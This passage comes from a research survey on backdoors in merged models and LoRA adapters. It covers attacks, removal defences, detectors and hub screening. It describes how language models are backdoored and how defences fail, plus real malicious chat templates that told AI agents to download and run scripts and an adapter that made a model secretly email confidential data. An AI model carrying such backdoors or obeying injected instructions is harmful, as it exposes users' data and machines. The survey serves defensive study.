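Five vectors gave the 97% rate, compared with 55% for two, 80% for three and 92% for four. On ImageNet100, five vectors raised the rate from 84% to almost 100%. Accuracy hardly changed. The coefficient was only 0.1, at which averaging ought to work well as a defence.

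For the defence, the defender trains a backdoor of their own with a simple known trigger, such as a white square, and subtracts its vector from the merge:

θ_defended = θ_merged − λ · β_known

The defender needs the base model and any suitable dataset, but not the attacker's trigger, target label or data. Subtracting one backdoor can weaken another because their vectors partly align. The cosine similarity between BadMerging and BadNets vectors was 0.50 to 0.67. Adding a BadNets vector to a model also made BadMerging more effective, so subtracting one should weaken it.

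With λ at 0.5, the defence reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27% to 11% on CIFAR100 and from 84% to 51% on ImageNet100, and lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points. It was less successful against the sparse attack. With four vectors, that attack's success rate fell from 92% to 65% on CIFAR100 but only from 99.9% to 99.1% on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues present the defence as a simple baseline.

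### Correcting the features instead of the weights

Subtraction can also remove useful skills, because a weight that contributes to a backdoor may contribute to ordinary tasks as well. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (June 2026) describes Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), a method that works on an image classifier's features. The defender trains an anti-backdoor model and mixes its task vector into the finished merge:

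θ_new = θ_base + (1 − t) · τ_merged + t · τ_anti

This dilutes the merged task vector, as averaging would, but the defender has also trained the added vector to counteract whatever backdoor remains.

Training would be slow if the defender had to build and test a new mixture of weights at every step. LFPM avoids this by relying on cross-task linearity, the observation that mixing two models fine-tuned from one base has nearly the same effect as mixing their features:

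g((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≈ (1 − t) · g(θ₁) + t · g(θ₂)

where g gives the features for an image. If L bounds the curvature of g, the error is at most t(1 − t) · (L/2) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖². The approximation is therefore most reliable when the two models are close together or when one has a much larger share than the other.

LFPM has two stages. The first looks for a substitute for the trigger. It learns to divide the features into a part that helps identify the correct label and a part that does not. It then learns a visual prompt P, a pattern added to images, that strongly changes the second part in the poisoned merged model but leaves the first nearly unchanged. This restriction matters because ordinary adversarial patterns can differ greatly from real triggers, and training against them can damage normal performance.

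The second stage trains the anti-backdoor model by solving

min over θ_anti, max over ΔP, of L( h[(1 − t) · g(x″; θ_merged) + t · g(x″; θ_anti)], y )

In this formula, L is the classification loss, x″ is an image with the pattern P + ΔP, h turns features into a label, and y is the correct label. The maximisation finds the small change ΔP that increases the loss most, and the minimisation trains the anti-backdoor model to correct it. Averaging the loss over several values of t makes the defence less dependent on one exact mixture.

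The defender needs the base model, the merged model and a set of labelled images, which need not come from the tasks in the merge. The experiments used 10,000 images from ImageNet. The defender does not need to know which contributor is malicious.

The main test merged six CLIP models. The attacker contributed a model for CIFAR100 and tried to make the merged model misclassify car models, which was another contributor's task. The table compares LFPM with subtracting a known backdoor and with PAM, a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The BadMerging attack used full fine-tuning, and the LoBAM attack used LoRA.

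| Defence | BadMerging: success rate | BadMerging: accuracy | LoBAM: success rate | LoBAM: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 63.6% | 86.1% | 58.4% |
| Subtraction | 64.2% | 42.9% | 8.6% | 38.8% |
| PAM | 4.4% | 46.7% | 3.1% | 52.2% |
| LFPM | 0.5% | 58.7% | 3.8% | 54.5% |

LFPM almost eliminated BadMerging and lowered accuracy by five points, far less than the other defences did. Against LoBAM, its advantage over PAM was small. Subtraction lowered accuracy by about 20 points in both tests, but by less than one point in the experiments of Pawlak and colleagues. Their main experiments merged models for one task, whereas these merges covered six, so subtraction could damage more skills.

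LFPM also reduced accuracy unevenly across tasks, which the average does not show. In the BadMerging test, accuracy fell from 62% to 46% on satellite images and from 43% to 33% on traffic signs, but by no more than three points on the other four tasks. The ImageNet photographs may differ too much from satellite images and traffic signs to preserve accuracy on those tasks. A defender with images from each task could test this explanation by adding them to the training set.

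LFPM also remained effective against an attacker who knew how it worked. This attacker trained the backdoor to use features similar to those of clean images and to keep working as the features moved between clean and triggered ones. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time without a defence and 2.4% of the time with LFPM, while average accuracy fell from 62.7% to 57.1%.

Applying LFPM or DAM to a generative language model would require changing the methods as well as the data, because DAM measures confidence over a fixed list of labels and LFPM needs one correct label for each training image. An open-ended request has many acceptable answers, and a backdoor may affect only a few words of an answer. Subtraction would be easier to try, since a defender can train a language model with a known trigger and compute its backdoor vector in the same way. But it would help only if backdoors in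 language models also resemble one another, and the evidence for that resemblance comes from backdoors triggered by small patches on images.

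## Removing a backdoor from an adapter or a fine-tuned model

A user who suspects that an adapter has a backdoor usually wants to remove it without losing the skill the adapter provides. Merging can weaken both, because it shrinks everything the adapter learned. Other methods retrain the suspect model, delete some of its weights or alter its activations while it runs. Checking that these methods worked is harder than applying them, because the user rarely knows the trigger.

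### What counts as removal

Like a study of an attack, a study of backdoor removal should measure the attack's success rate with and without the trigger, and the model's score on its advertised task. The task score is needed because a removal method that lowers the success rate to 0% may also have broken the model.

Further training on harmless data can also test whether a treatment removed a backdoor or only suppressed it, since a suppressed backdoor might return. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a similar problem with unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

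### Retraining, pruning and consistency training

Clean fine-tuning continues the model's training on correct examples. As the experiments on poisoned base models showed, it often leaves the backdoor in place.

Fine-pruning targets internal units that stay nearly inactive on clean inputs and respond when the trigger appears. In its classic form, the defender runs clean examples through the model, removes the least active units, and then fine-tunes the model to repair the damage. The method should work poorly if the backdoor uses the same units as the model's ordinary skill.

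CROW, the consistency training that had mixed results against SMOKE, penalises abrupt changes in a model's internal representation from one layer to the next. The representation of a clean input tends to change smoothly across layers, while a trigger can cause an abrupt change. About 100 clean examples are enough for this training.

### Diluting an outsourced model

The conflict-model defence, which merges a suspect model with a clean one, has a newer version for outsourced fine-tuning, described in *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026). In this setting, a customer sends a pretrained model and a dataset to a company, which returns the fine-tuned model. The company controls the training and can plant any backdoor. But the customer still has the dataset and can use about a tenth of it to train a clean LoRA model for the merge. Chen and colleagues call this knowledge dilution.

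Their merging method, spherical interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

θ_merged = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ] · θ_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ] · θ_clean

where t is the clean model's share and φ is the angle between the two weight vectors. For two models fine-tuned from one base, φ should be small, which makes the two multipliers almost equal to 1 − t and t. At an angle of 0.1 radians and t = 0.5, each is 0.5006. The method is then practically a weighted average, and a plain weighted average did equally well in the researchers' own comparison on Llama-2.

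The defence also adds dictionary definitions of the input's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. This part is weaker. Chen and colleagues examined 20 of its failures. In seven, the program had picked uninformative keywords, and in five it had added a definition for the wrong sense of a word. In the other eight, the definitions were correct but the backdoor still worked.

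The table gives attack success rates for film-review classifiers with a backdoor whose trigger has several parts.

| Treatment | GPT2-XL | Llama-2 | DeepSeek-R1 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 88.0% |
| Pruning alone | 99.4% | 95.9% | 84.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 37.5% | 33.2% | 55.4% |
| Lethe | 3.6% | 6.6% | 3.3% |

Lethe lowered accuracy by less than two points on GPT2-XL and slightly raised it on the other two models. Clean fine-tuning looks useless here, but it worked against another backdoor that the attacker had written directly into the weights, cutting its success rate from 98% to 1.5% in GPT2-XL and from 100% to 4.6% in Llama-2. How well a removal method works therefore depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

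Lethe reduced the success rate of a backdoor spread over several conversation turns from 65% to 9.5% in GPT2-XL, from 38% to 8% in Llama-2 and from 75% to 16% in DeepSeek-R1. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens during generation, did better on DeepSeek-R1, at 11%. Lethe also nearly eliminated a backdoor that inserts a line of code. But the models in that test solved only 7% to 13% of the programming problems before treatment, so the test provides little evidence about whether Lethe would preserve real coding skill.

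Someone who downloads a stranger's adapter usually doesn't have its training data. Chen and colleagues instead used 1,600 examples that GPT-5 wrote from five samples. On emotion classification with Llama-2, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 6.7%, compared with 3.1% for real data, but accuracy was 86% instead of 93%. Treating a model that had no backdoor changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point.

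Lethe did about as well as the older version against an attacker who subtracted a clean model in advance. Another attacker, who hid the trigger among the dictionary definitions, still succeeded 13.5% of the time.

### Why adapters need a different treatment

Many removal methods change the whole model, which is a problem for adapters when the base model is trusted and shared. A base model with 8 billion weights takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and a service can keep one copy in memory for dozens of adapters. If the service prunes the combined weights W + BA to clean one adapter, it also changes W. The other adapters were trained with the original W, so the service needs a second full copy of the model. The pruned result usually can't be saved as a small adapter file either, because deleting scattered weights is not a low-rank change.

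Clean fine-tuning avoids this if it trains only the adapter. Dilution can avoid it too. With a plain weighted average, the merged model is

θ_base + t · τ_clean + (1 − t) · τ_suspect

so the base model's weights stay at full strength. If both task vectors come from LoRA adapters, their weighted sum is another LoRA adapter, with a rank no higher than the two ranks added together.

### Steering an adapter back towards refusal

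*LoRA-Patch* (November 2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's activations as it runs, without changing the base model or the adapter file. The user needs a trusted base model and small sets of harmful and harmless prompts, but does not need to know the trigger. The experiments cover one kind of payload, compliance with harmful requests.

The method starts from a model's refusal direction in each layer:

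r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

In the experiments, a clean maths adapter moved the refusal direction moderately, and five poisoned adapters moved it much further, especially in the late layers. This is the evidence for the claim that poisoning distorts an adapter's directions relative to the base model. But the comparison used only one clean adapter per model, and the poisoned adapters had all learned to answer harmful requests. A backdoor with an unrelated payload, such as mentioning a company, might not move the refusal direction.

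To build the patch, the program scales the base model's refusal direction to length 1, giving b, and does the same for the adapted model, giving c. It then takes the part of c that is perpendicular to b and scales that to length 1 as well:

o = c − (c · b)b, ô = o / ‖o‖

While the model runs, the patch changes the activation h in each of the last eight layers to

h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6ô

Suppose b is (1, 0) and c is (0.6, 0.8). Then ô is (0, 1), and the patch adds (1.1, 0.6). If the adapter had moved the direction less, making c (0.8, 0.6), the patch would add the same amount. The amount therefore doesn't depend on how badly the adapter is distorted. The patch applies it to every input, with or without the trigger, which in effect makes the model more likely to refuse.

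The poisoned adapters solved maths problems and had five types of trigger: a word, a topic, a phrase, a combination of all three, and any one of the three. The table gives average attack success rates, and the model's maths accuracy before and after the patch.

| Model | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | Pruning alone | CROW | LoRA-Patch | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 78.4% | 80.2% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 72.3% → 70.3% |
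| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 72.7% | 75.0% | 71.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% → 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.2% | 78.6% | 75.8% | 78.6% | 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% |

LoRA-Patch was the only treatment that made much difference, and building a patch took less than 20 seconds. But the backdoors still worked 39% to 50% of the time on average after patching. The other treatments were also tested in weak forms. The fine-tuning used only 300 examples, and the pruning, labelled fine-pruning in the study, was not followed by fine-tuning, the step that made most of the difference in the Lethe experiments.

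On adapters for commonsense questions, the patch reduced the average success rate to 42% on Llama-3-8B but only to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B and 71% on Mistral. Building the patch for Llama-3-8B from harmless general instructions instead of harmless maths questions lowered the average success rate on the maths adapters from 39% to 23% and slightly raised accuracy.

Steering the wrong layers broke the model. Patching the middle layers gave an attack success rate and maths accuracy of 0%. Patching every layer also gave 0% accuracy, but the attack success rate was 100%, perhaps because garbled text contains no refusal.

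*LoRA-Patch* also tests an attacker who knows the method and trains the adapter with a penalty to keep its refusal direction close to the base model's. The patch reduced this attack's average success rate from 79% to 62%, compared with 79% to 35% for ordinary backdoors. The paper tests only one penalty strength, so an attacker who tried others might do better.

The published success rates cover only prompts with the trigger, so they don't measure how the patch affects other harmful requests. Maths problems can't test whether it makes the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The study also didn't test the effect of further training. The backdoor is still in the adapter file, so anyone who merges the adapter also merges the backdoor, and it returns at full strength if somebody loads the adapter without the patch.

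### When steering fails

Harabor, Ye and colleagues had less success with steering in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026). They tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights by pushing the models' activations in particular directions. Their main direction, which came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for backdoored models, worked no better than random ones. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the models.

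A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block it. The failure also shows that a direction that helps detect a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. LoRA-Patch may have done better because it doesn't have to find the backdoor. Any push towards refusal works against a payload of harmful compliance.

Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers, because picking the right letter is much easier than writing a coherent paragraph. LoRA-Patch's commonsense scores come from a multiple-choice test, although its maths scores do not.

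### The same defences on other models and attacks

Most removal methods seem most effective in the paper that introduces them. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated many published attacks and defences on small models with 1 to 4 billion weights, and tested defences against attacks from other stages of a model's life.

Li and colleagues tested three treatments on a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests when the prompt contains a long literary quotation. The first trains the model on 50 examples of refusals. The second, Antidote, prunes the weights that matter most on harmful examples. The third, Safe LoRA, changes only the adapter. It compares a safety-trained model with its original version to find weight changes associated with safety, then projects the adapter layers that deviate most from these changes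 onto them. The table gives attack success rates before and after each treatment. "Instruct" marks the safety-trained models.

| Model | Training on refusals | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3B | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen-4B | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
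| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so a change of a few percentage points could be chance. The larger changes include both improvements and harm. Training on refusals nearly removed the backdoor from Qwen-4B-Instruct, but it made Llama-3B answer every harmful request without the trigger, up from 10%. Antidote raised that rate in Llama-3B from 4% to 88%. The starting rates also differ widely. In Qwen-4B-Instruct, the untreated backdoor worked 56% of the time in one experiment and 4% and 8% in the others, a bigger difference than most of the treatments produced.

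BEEAR, another removal method, finds a change to the model's activations that makes it give harmful answers, then trains the model to refuse even with that change in place. It cut this backdoor's success rate from 52% to zero in Qwen-4B but only from 88% to 55% in Llama-3B. Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably, because it uses the model's own refusals as training examples.

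Safe LoRA did much worse against *LoRATK*, the attack that merges a feed-forward backdoor into a useful adapter. The attack's success rate fell by at most four percentage points and stayed between 87% and 93%. Li and colleagues suggest that safety training mostly changes the attention layers, which would leave few safety-related weight changes for Safe LoRA to use in the feed-forward layers.

EmbedX, which hides its trigger in the table that turns tokens into vectors, was even harder to counter. Safe LoRA eliminated the backdoor in one of six tests, but in four others it still worked at least 80% of the time. Against three defences that prepare a model before fine-tuning, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time. An ordinary LoRA adapter doesn't change the token table, so this attack is mainly a concern for complete checkpoints.

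Detection transferred poorly too. BEAT, which looks for inputs that switch off refusals, was nearly perfect in its original tests. Against the literary-quotation backdoor, it caught at most 2% of triggered inputs at a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary ones. Anyone relying on BEAT to catch what a removal missed should first check that it works on their model.

Some attacks also transferred badly. Attacks that edit a few weights directly had less effect on newer models. A backdoor planted in one language never worked in another, although earlier work had reported success rates above 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that their small models lack the multilingual ability this requires, so larger models may still be vulnerable. Adapter attacks did not weaken like this. With *LoRATK*, Qwen-4B-Instruct answered about 90% of harmful requests, up from 1–2%.

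### What a user can verify without the trigger

Without the trigger, a user can't measure the attack success rate and so can't directly confirm that a removal worked. The user can compare the model's written answers on the advertised task before and after the removal attempt, check that it still refuses harmful requests, and repeat both tests after further training. These tests can expose damage, including a general loss of refusals, but a model with an intact backdoor can pass them all.

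If a scanner such as the one by Bullwinkel and colleagues finds the trigger before treatment, the user can run the same triggered prompts on the original and treated models. If the payload appears in none of 300 such prompts after treatment, its true rate on prompts of that kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to that trigger, and the model may have another.

Scanning only after treatment is much less informative, because treatment, like merging, may erase the memorised examples without disabling the backdoor. Scanners also fail on untreated models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports a benchmark in which some techniques flagged poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward and assurance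 against unknown ones as harder.

A user can also test the treatment by planting a harmless backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the adapter and treating the copy. If the planted backdoor survives, the treatment is probably unreliable. Even if it disappears, the unknown backdoor may remain, because results vary so much between kinds of backdoor.

LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so unloading a backdoored adapter restores the original model exactly, removing both the backdoor and the skill the adapter added. If the base model is trusted, the user can verify this removal without knowing the trigger. A user who has already merged the adapter by adding BA to W needs a clean copy of the base model to restore the original.

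## Screening shared models in practice

Rejecting a backdoored adapter is easier than cleaning it, because the reviewer doesn't have to find the trigger or preserve the skill it was trained for. But new models appear faster than anyone can examine them closely, and many standard checks scan the file without testing how the weights affect the model's behaviour.

### How many shared models there are

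Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's summer report, the total rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or about 2,500 a day. Of these models, 85.6% have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, while 1.5% of the repositories (the folders that hold a model's files) account for 99.2% of downloads.

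The platform could cover nearly all downloads by inspecting that 1.5%, about 44,000 repositories. This would not protect the first users of a new model, though, and an attacker targeting a particular company needs only one download.

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public LoRA adapter files for seven base models and found a median rank of 16. The most popular 1% received 30% of the downloads, so adapter use is less concentrated than model use overall.

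Merged models are harder to count, because a merged model looks like any other checkpoint unless its publisher names the parents. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used such declarations to draw family trees for 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Only 67% of the models had a model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, gives 151,448 derivatives for Alibaba's Qwen models, a figure that covers more than merges. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations from the original, and anyone reviewing one of these has several trainers to consider.

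Most people who use adapters may not combine them. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 20.7% of requests to one commercial image-generation service used one adapter and 1.6% used several, so about one in 14 requests with adapters combined them. Hobbyists who run a generator on their own computers may combine adapters more often.

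### What OWASP advises

General security guidance now covers adapters and merging. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* is the third entry in the list of common language model risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. It warns that a malicious adapter can compromise a sound base model, either when developers merge it in a shared project or when a server downloads it and applies it to a running model. It adds that attackers can use merging to get around reviews, and that a model card does not guarantee where a model came from.

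OWASP recommends ten measures, including trusted suppliers, signed files, an inventory of components, and tests that match the intended use. It also warns that an attacker can fine-tune a model to pass published benchmarks. The ten measures don't include a separate test of the merged model, which is necessary because merging-conditional backdoors become active only after merging.

### Demonstrated and observed attacks

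OWASP's two examples of malicious adapters are invented scenarios. In one, a compromised supplier provides an adapter that somebody merges into a language model. In the other, an attacker infiltrates the supplier. OWASP also cites PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers edited a model's weights to make it spread false information, then uploaded it to Hugging Face to show that the platform would not stop them. OWASP calls this "an actual attack", and *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, cites it as proof that such attacks have happened "in the wild". The attacks on adapters and merged models in the earlier sections are also demonstrations.

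Attackers targeted real users in November 2026. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). All five used GGUF, a file format for running language models on personal computers.

All five attacks used the chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, and none relied on trained weights. In two models from one account, the template added an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it unpacked a malicious program from the end of the model file, a part that the software that loads the weights does not read. In three models from another account, the template inserted a false instruction when the user's message contained a common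 phrase, telling any AI agent with access to the computer's command line to download and run a script.

Those three models would seem to a user to have a backdoor, since a phrase switches on a harmful behaviour. But the mechanism is readable text, so a scanner can find it without running the model. Düzgün's tool removes the text by rebuilding the file with the same weights, so it would not remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

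ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the first account uploaded its models with harmless templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. Antivirus programs and standard model-file scanners raised no alert.

Düzgün searched for malicious templates and hidden data and found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. This rate is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights, because a trained-in backdoor involves neither malicious templates nor hidden data.

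Neither OWASP nor Düzgün describes a confirmed case in which an attacker used a trained-in backdoor in a shared adapter against real users. This is weak evidence that no such adapter exists, because most users would never enter the trigger, and those who saw the payload might take it for an ordinary mistake. A user who became suspicious would rarely have the training data to prove anything. If 20 backdoored adapters were in circulation and each had a 2% chance of being discovered and reported, the chance of no reports would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

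Such attacks may still be rare, because a malicious template requires no training and is much easier to make. But a public demonstration can give early warning of real attacks. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in GGUF templates in July 2025, 16 months before the scan found real attackers using them.

### What files, signatures and records can establish

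OWASP and Red Hat, a business software company, recommend several checks that come from ordinary software security. One uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and the hash changes if any part of the file changes. A publisher can sign the hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record describes who trained a model, from which base and on what data.

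| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File scan | The file has no known malware, hidden data or suspicious template | What the weights do |
| Numbers-only format | Loading the weights runs no code | What the weights do, and what a separate template does |
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody approved | Whether the approved file was safe |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key vouched for the file | Whether that person is honest and had clean data |
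| Provenance record | What the publisher states about the training | Whether the statements are true and the data was clean |
| Component inventory | Which models and adapters a product contains | Whether any of them is safe |

Safetensors, a common file format that stores only numbers, would have blocked half of the November attack. Düzgün explains that its loader rejects any file that the weights do not fill exactly, so a program cannot be hidden at the end. The other half of the attack would still work because the template is in a separate file.

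An adapter can pass every check in the table and still have a backdoor. Suppose an honest trainer collects examples from the internet and a few dozen of them are poisoned, which was enough to create a backdoor in Lelle's experiments. The trainer saves the adapter in a safe format, signs it, and truthfully lists the dataset. None of these steps removes the backdoor. A dishonest trainer can sign an adapter just as easily.

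Signatures and records make it harder for an attacker to replace a trusted file or imitate a known publisher. If somebody later finds a backdoor in an adapter, an inventory shows which products contain it, and investigators can use its signature to find other files by the same publisher.

Weight-based detectors have caught many familiar backdoor attacks without running the model, so Verma and Patel overstate the problem in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* when they call backdoored models nearly invisible to static analysis. They say the same of inventories and code review, and there they are right.

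### Two companies' own accounts

In September 2026, Red Hat reported reproducing another group's attack using a 35-megabyte adapter. When a user showed the model confidential research, it emailed a copy to an outside address and then replied normally. The test used invented data and a harmless stand-in for the email tool. In the published comparison, the model with the adapter leaked data on both prompts that contained confidential material but not on the two ordinary prompts. The base model leaked nothing. The test shows that the attack can work, but four prompts are too few to estimate how often it does.

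Red Hat recommends storing approved adapters in a private registry and identifying each by its hash. A label such as "latest" can later refer to a different file, as it would have for the models whose templates changed in November. Servers should load approved adapters only at startup, because vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has an optional setting that lets anyone who can reach the server add an adapter while it runs. Red Hat also recommends signed provenance records and a security test before each release.

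Most of these measures keep out unapproved adapters, so an approved adapter with an undiscovered backdoor would get past them. Only the security test examines how the model behaves. Red Hat does not scan the weights for backdoors and gives no detection rate. Its article also promotes the company's own products, so it is better evidence of what operators can control than of how well the controls work.

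CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) addresses detection more directly. The security company says its researchers developed a two-stage way to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. This too is a vendor's account of its own work.

### A review from download to merged model

Suppose a developer wants to merge two adapters, one for writing style and one for database queries, into an assistant that can send email.

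The developer first checks where each part came from and records the hashes of the adapters and the base model. The developer also checks the publisher's account closely, because OWASP describes attackers who imitate a popular model that is no longer available. Each adapter must also match the base model its publisher names. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that only six of 80 randomly chosen adapters for two families of base models passed an audit for their declared base. The most common failure was a mismatch with that base. On three other base models, 0% to 15% passed. Most of these failures are probably due to careless labelling, but testing an adapter on the wrong base model reveals little about how it behaves on the right one.

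The developer next scans the file for executable code and for data outside the weights, and reads any chat template. An ordinary antivirus program is not enough, as the November case shows. The developer can also run the model with a template they have reviewed, instead of the one in the file.

The third step is to compare the adapter's weights with those of clean adapters for the same base model. A high detector score is a reason to investigate. Detectors are much less reliable on unfamiliar attacks, so an adapter with a low score may still contain a backdoor. Microsoft recommends using its trigger scanner, which runs the model, as only one part of a wider defence.

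The developer then tests each adapter separately on the base model and compares the results with the base model's. The tests should include ordinary tasks, harmful requests and any likely triggers from the earlier steps. For an assistant with tools, Red Hat suggests some prompts that should lead to no action and others that contain material that looks confidential. The developer must read the log of actions as well as the replies, because in Red Hat's reproduction the replies looked normal while the model sent the data away. Coding agents need the same care. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer.

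Finally, the developer repeats the behavioural tests on the merged model, since a merging-conditional backdoor is inactive in the separate parts. The tests should use the same merging method, coefficients, numerical precision and template that users will get. The hardware may also need to match. *Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, describes weights that stayed dormant on an NVIDIA processor but ran a command on an Apple one, because the two processors round slightly differently. The developer should save the merged model's hash and test again after any change.

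If the merged model misbehaves, removing one adapter at a time can help find the cause. But removing either adapter of a matched pair such as LoRango's stops the payload, so the developer cannot assume that the remaining one is clean.

A model that passes all these tests may still have a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried. Even without knowing the trigger, the developer can limit the damage by letting the assistant send email only to approved addresses.

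### Why a hub cannot test every combination

A hub can test adapters one at a time, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of adapters. With 1,000 adapters for one base model, the number of pairs is

1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500

and there are 166,167,000 groups of three. If each test took one minute, one machine would need about 17 hours for the single adapters, 347 days for the pairs and 316 years for the groups of three. Each new adapter would add at least 1,000 more pairs.

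These figures assume one setting for each combination. If users chose from five strengths for each adapter, every pair would have 25 versions, bringing the total to about 12.5 million tests. Testing one strength isn't enough, because SMOKE worked well when three models were averaged but mostly failed when four were.

The hub could start with the combinations people are most likely to use. Suppose the most popular 1% of these adapters, ten in all, received 30% of the downloads, as in Kliukovkin's census. They form 45 pairs, which one machine could test in 45 minutes. If users chose the two adapters independently, in proportion to downloads, those pairs would account for roughly 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the pairs in use. The other 91% would be spread over nearly half a million pairs, and users would have to test those themselves.
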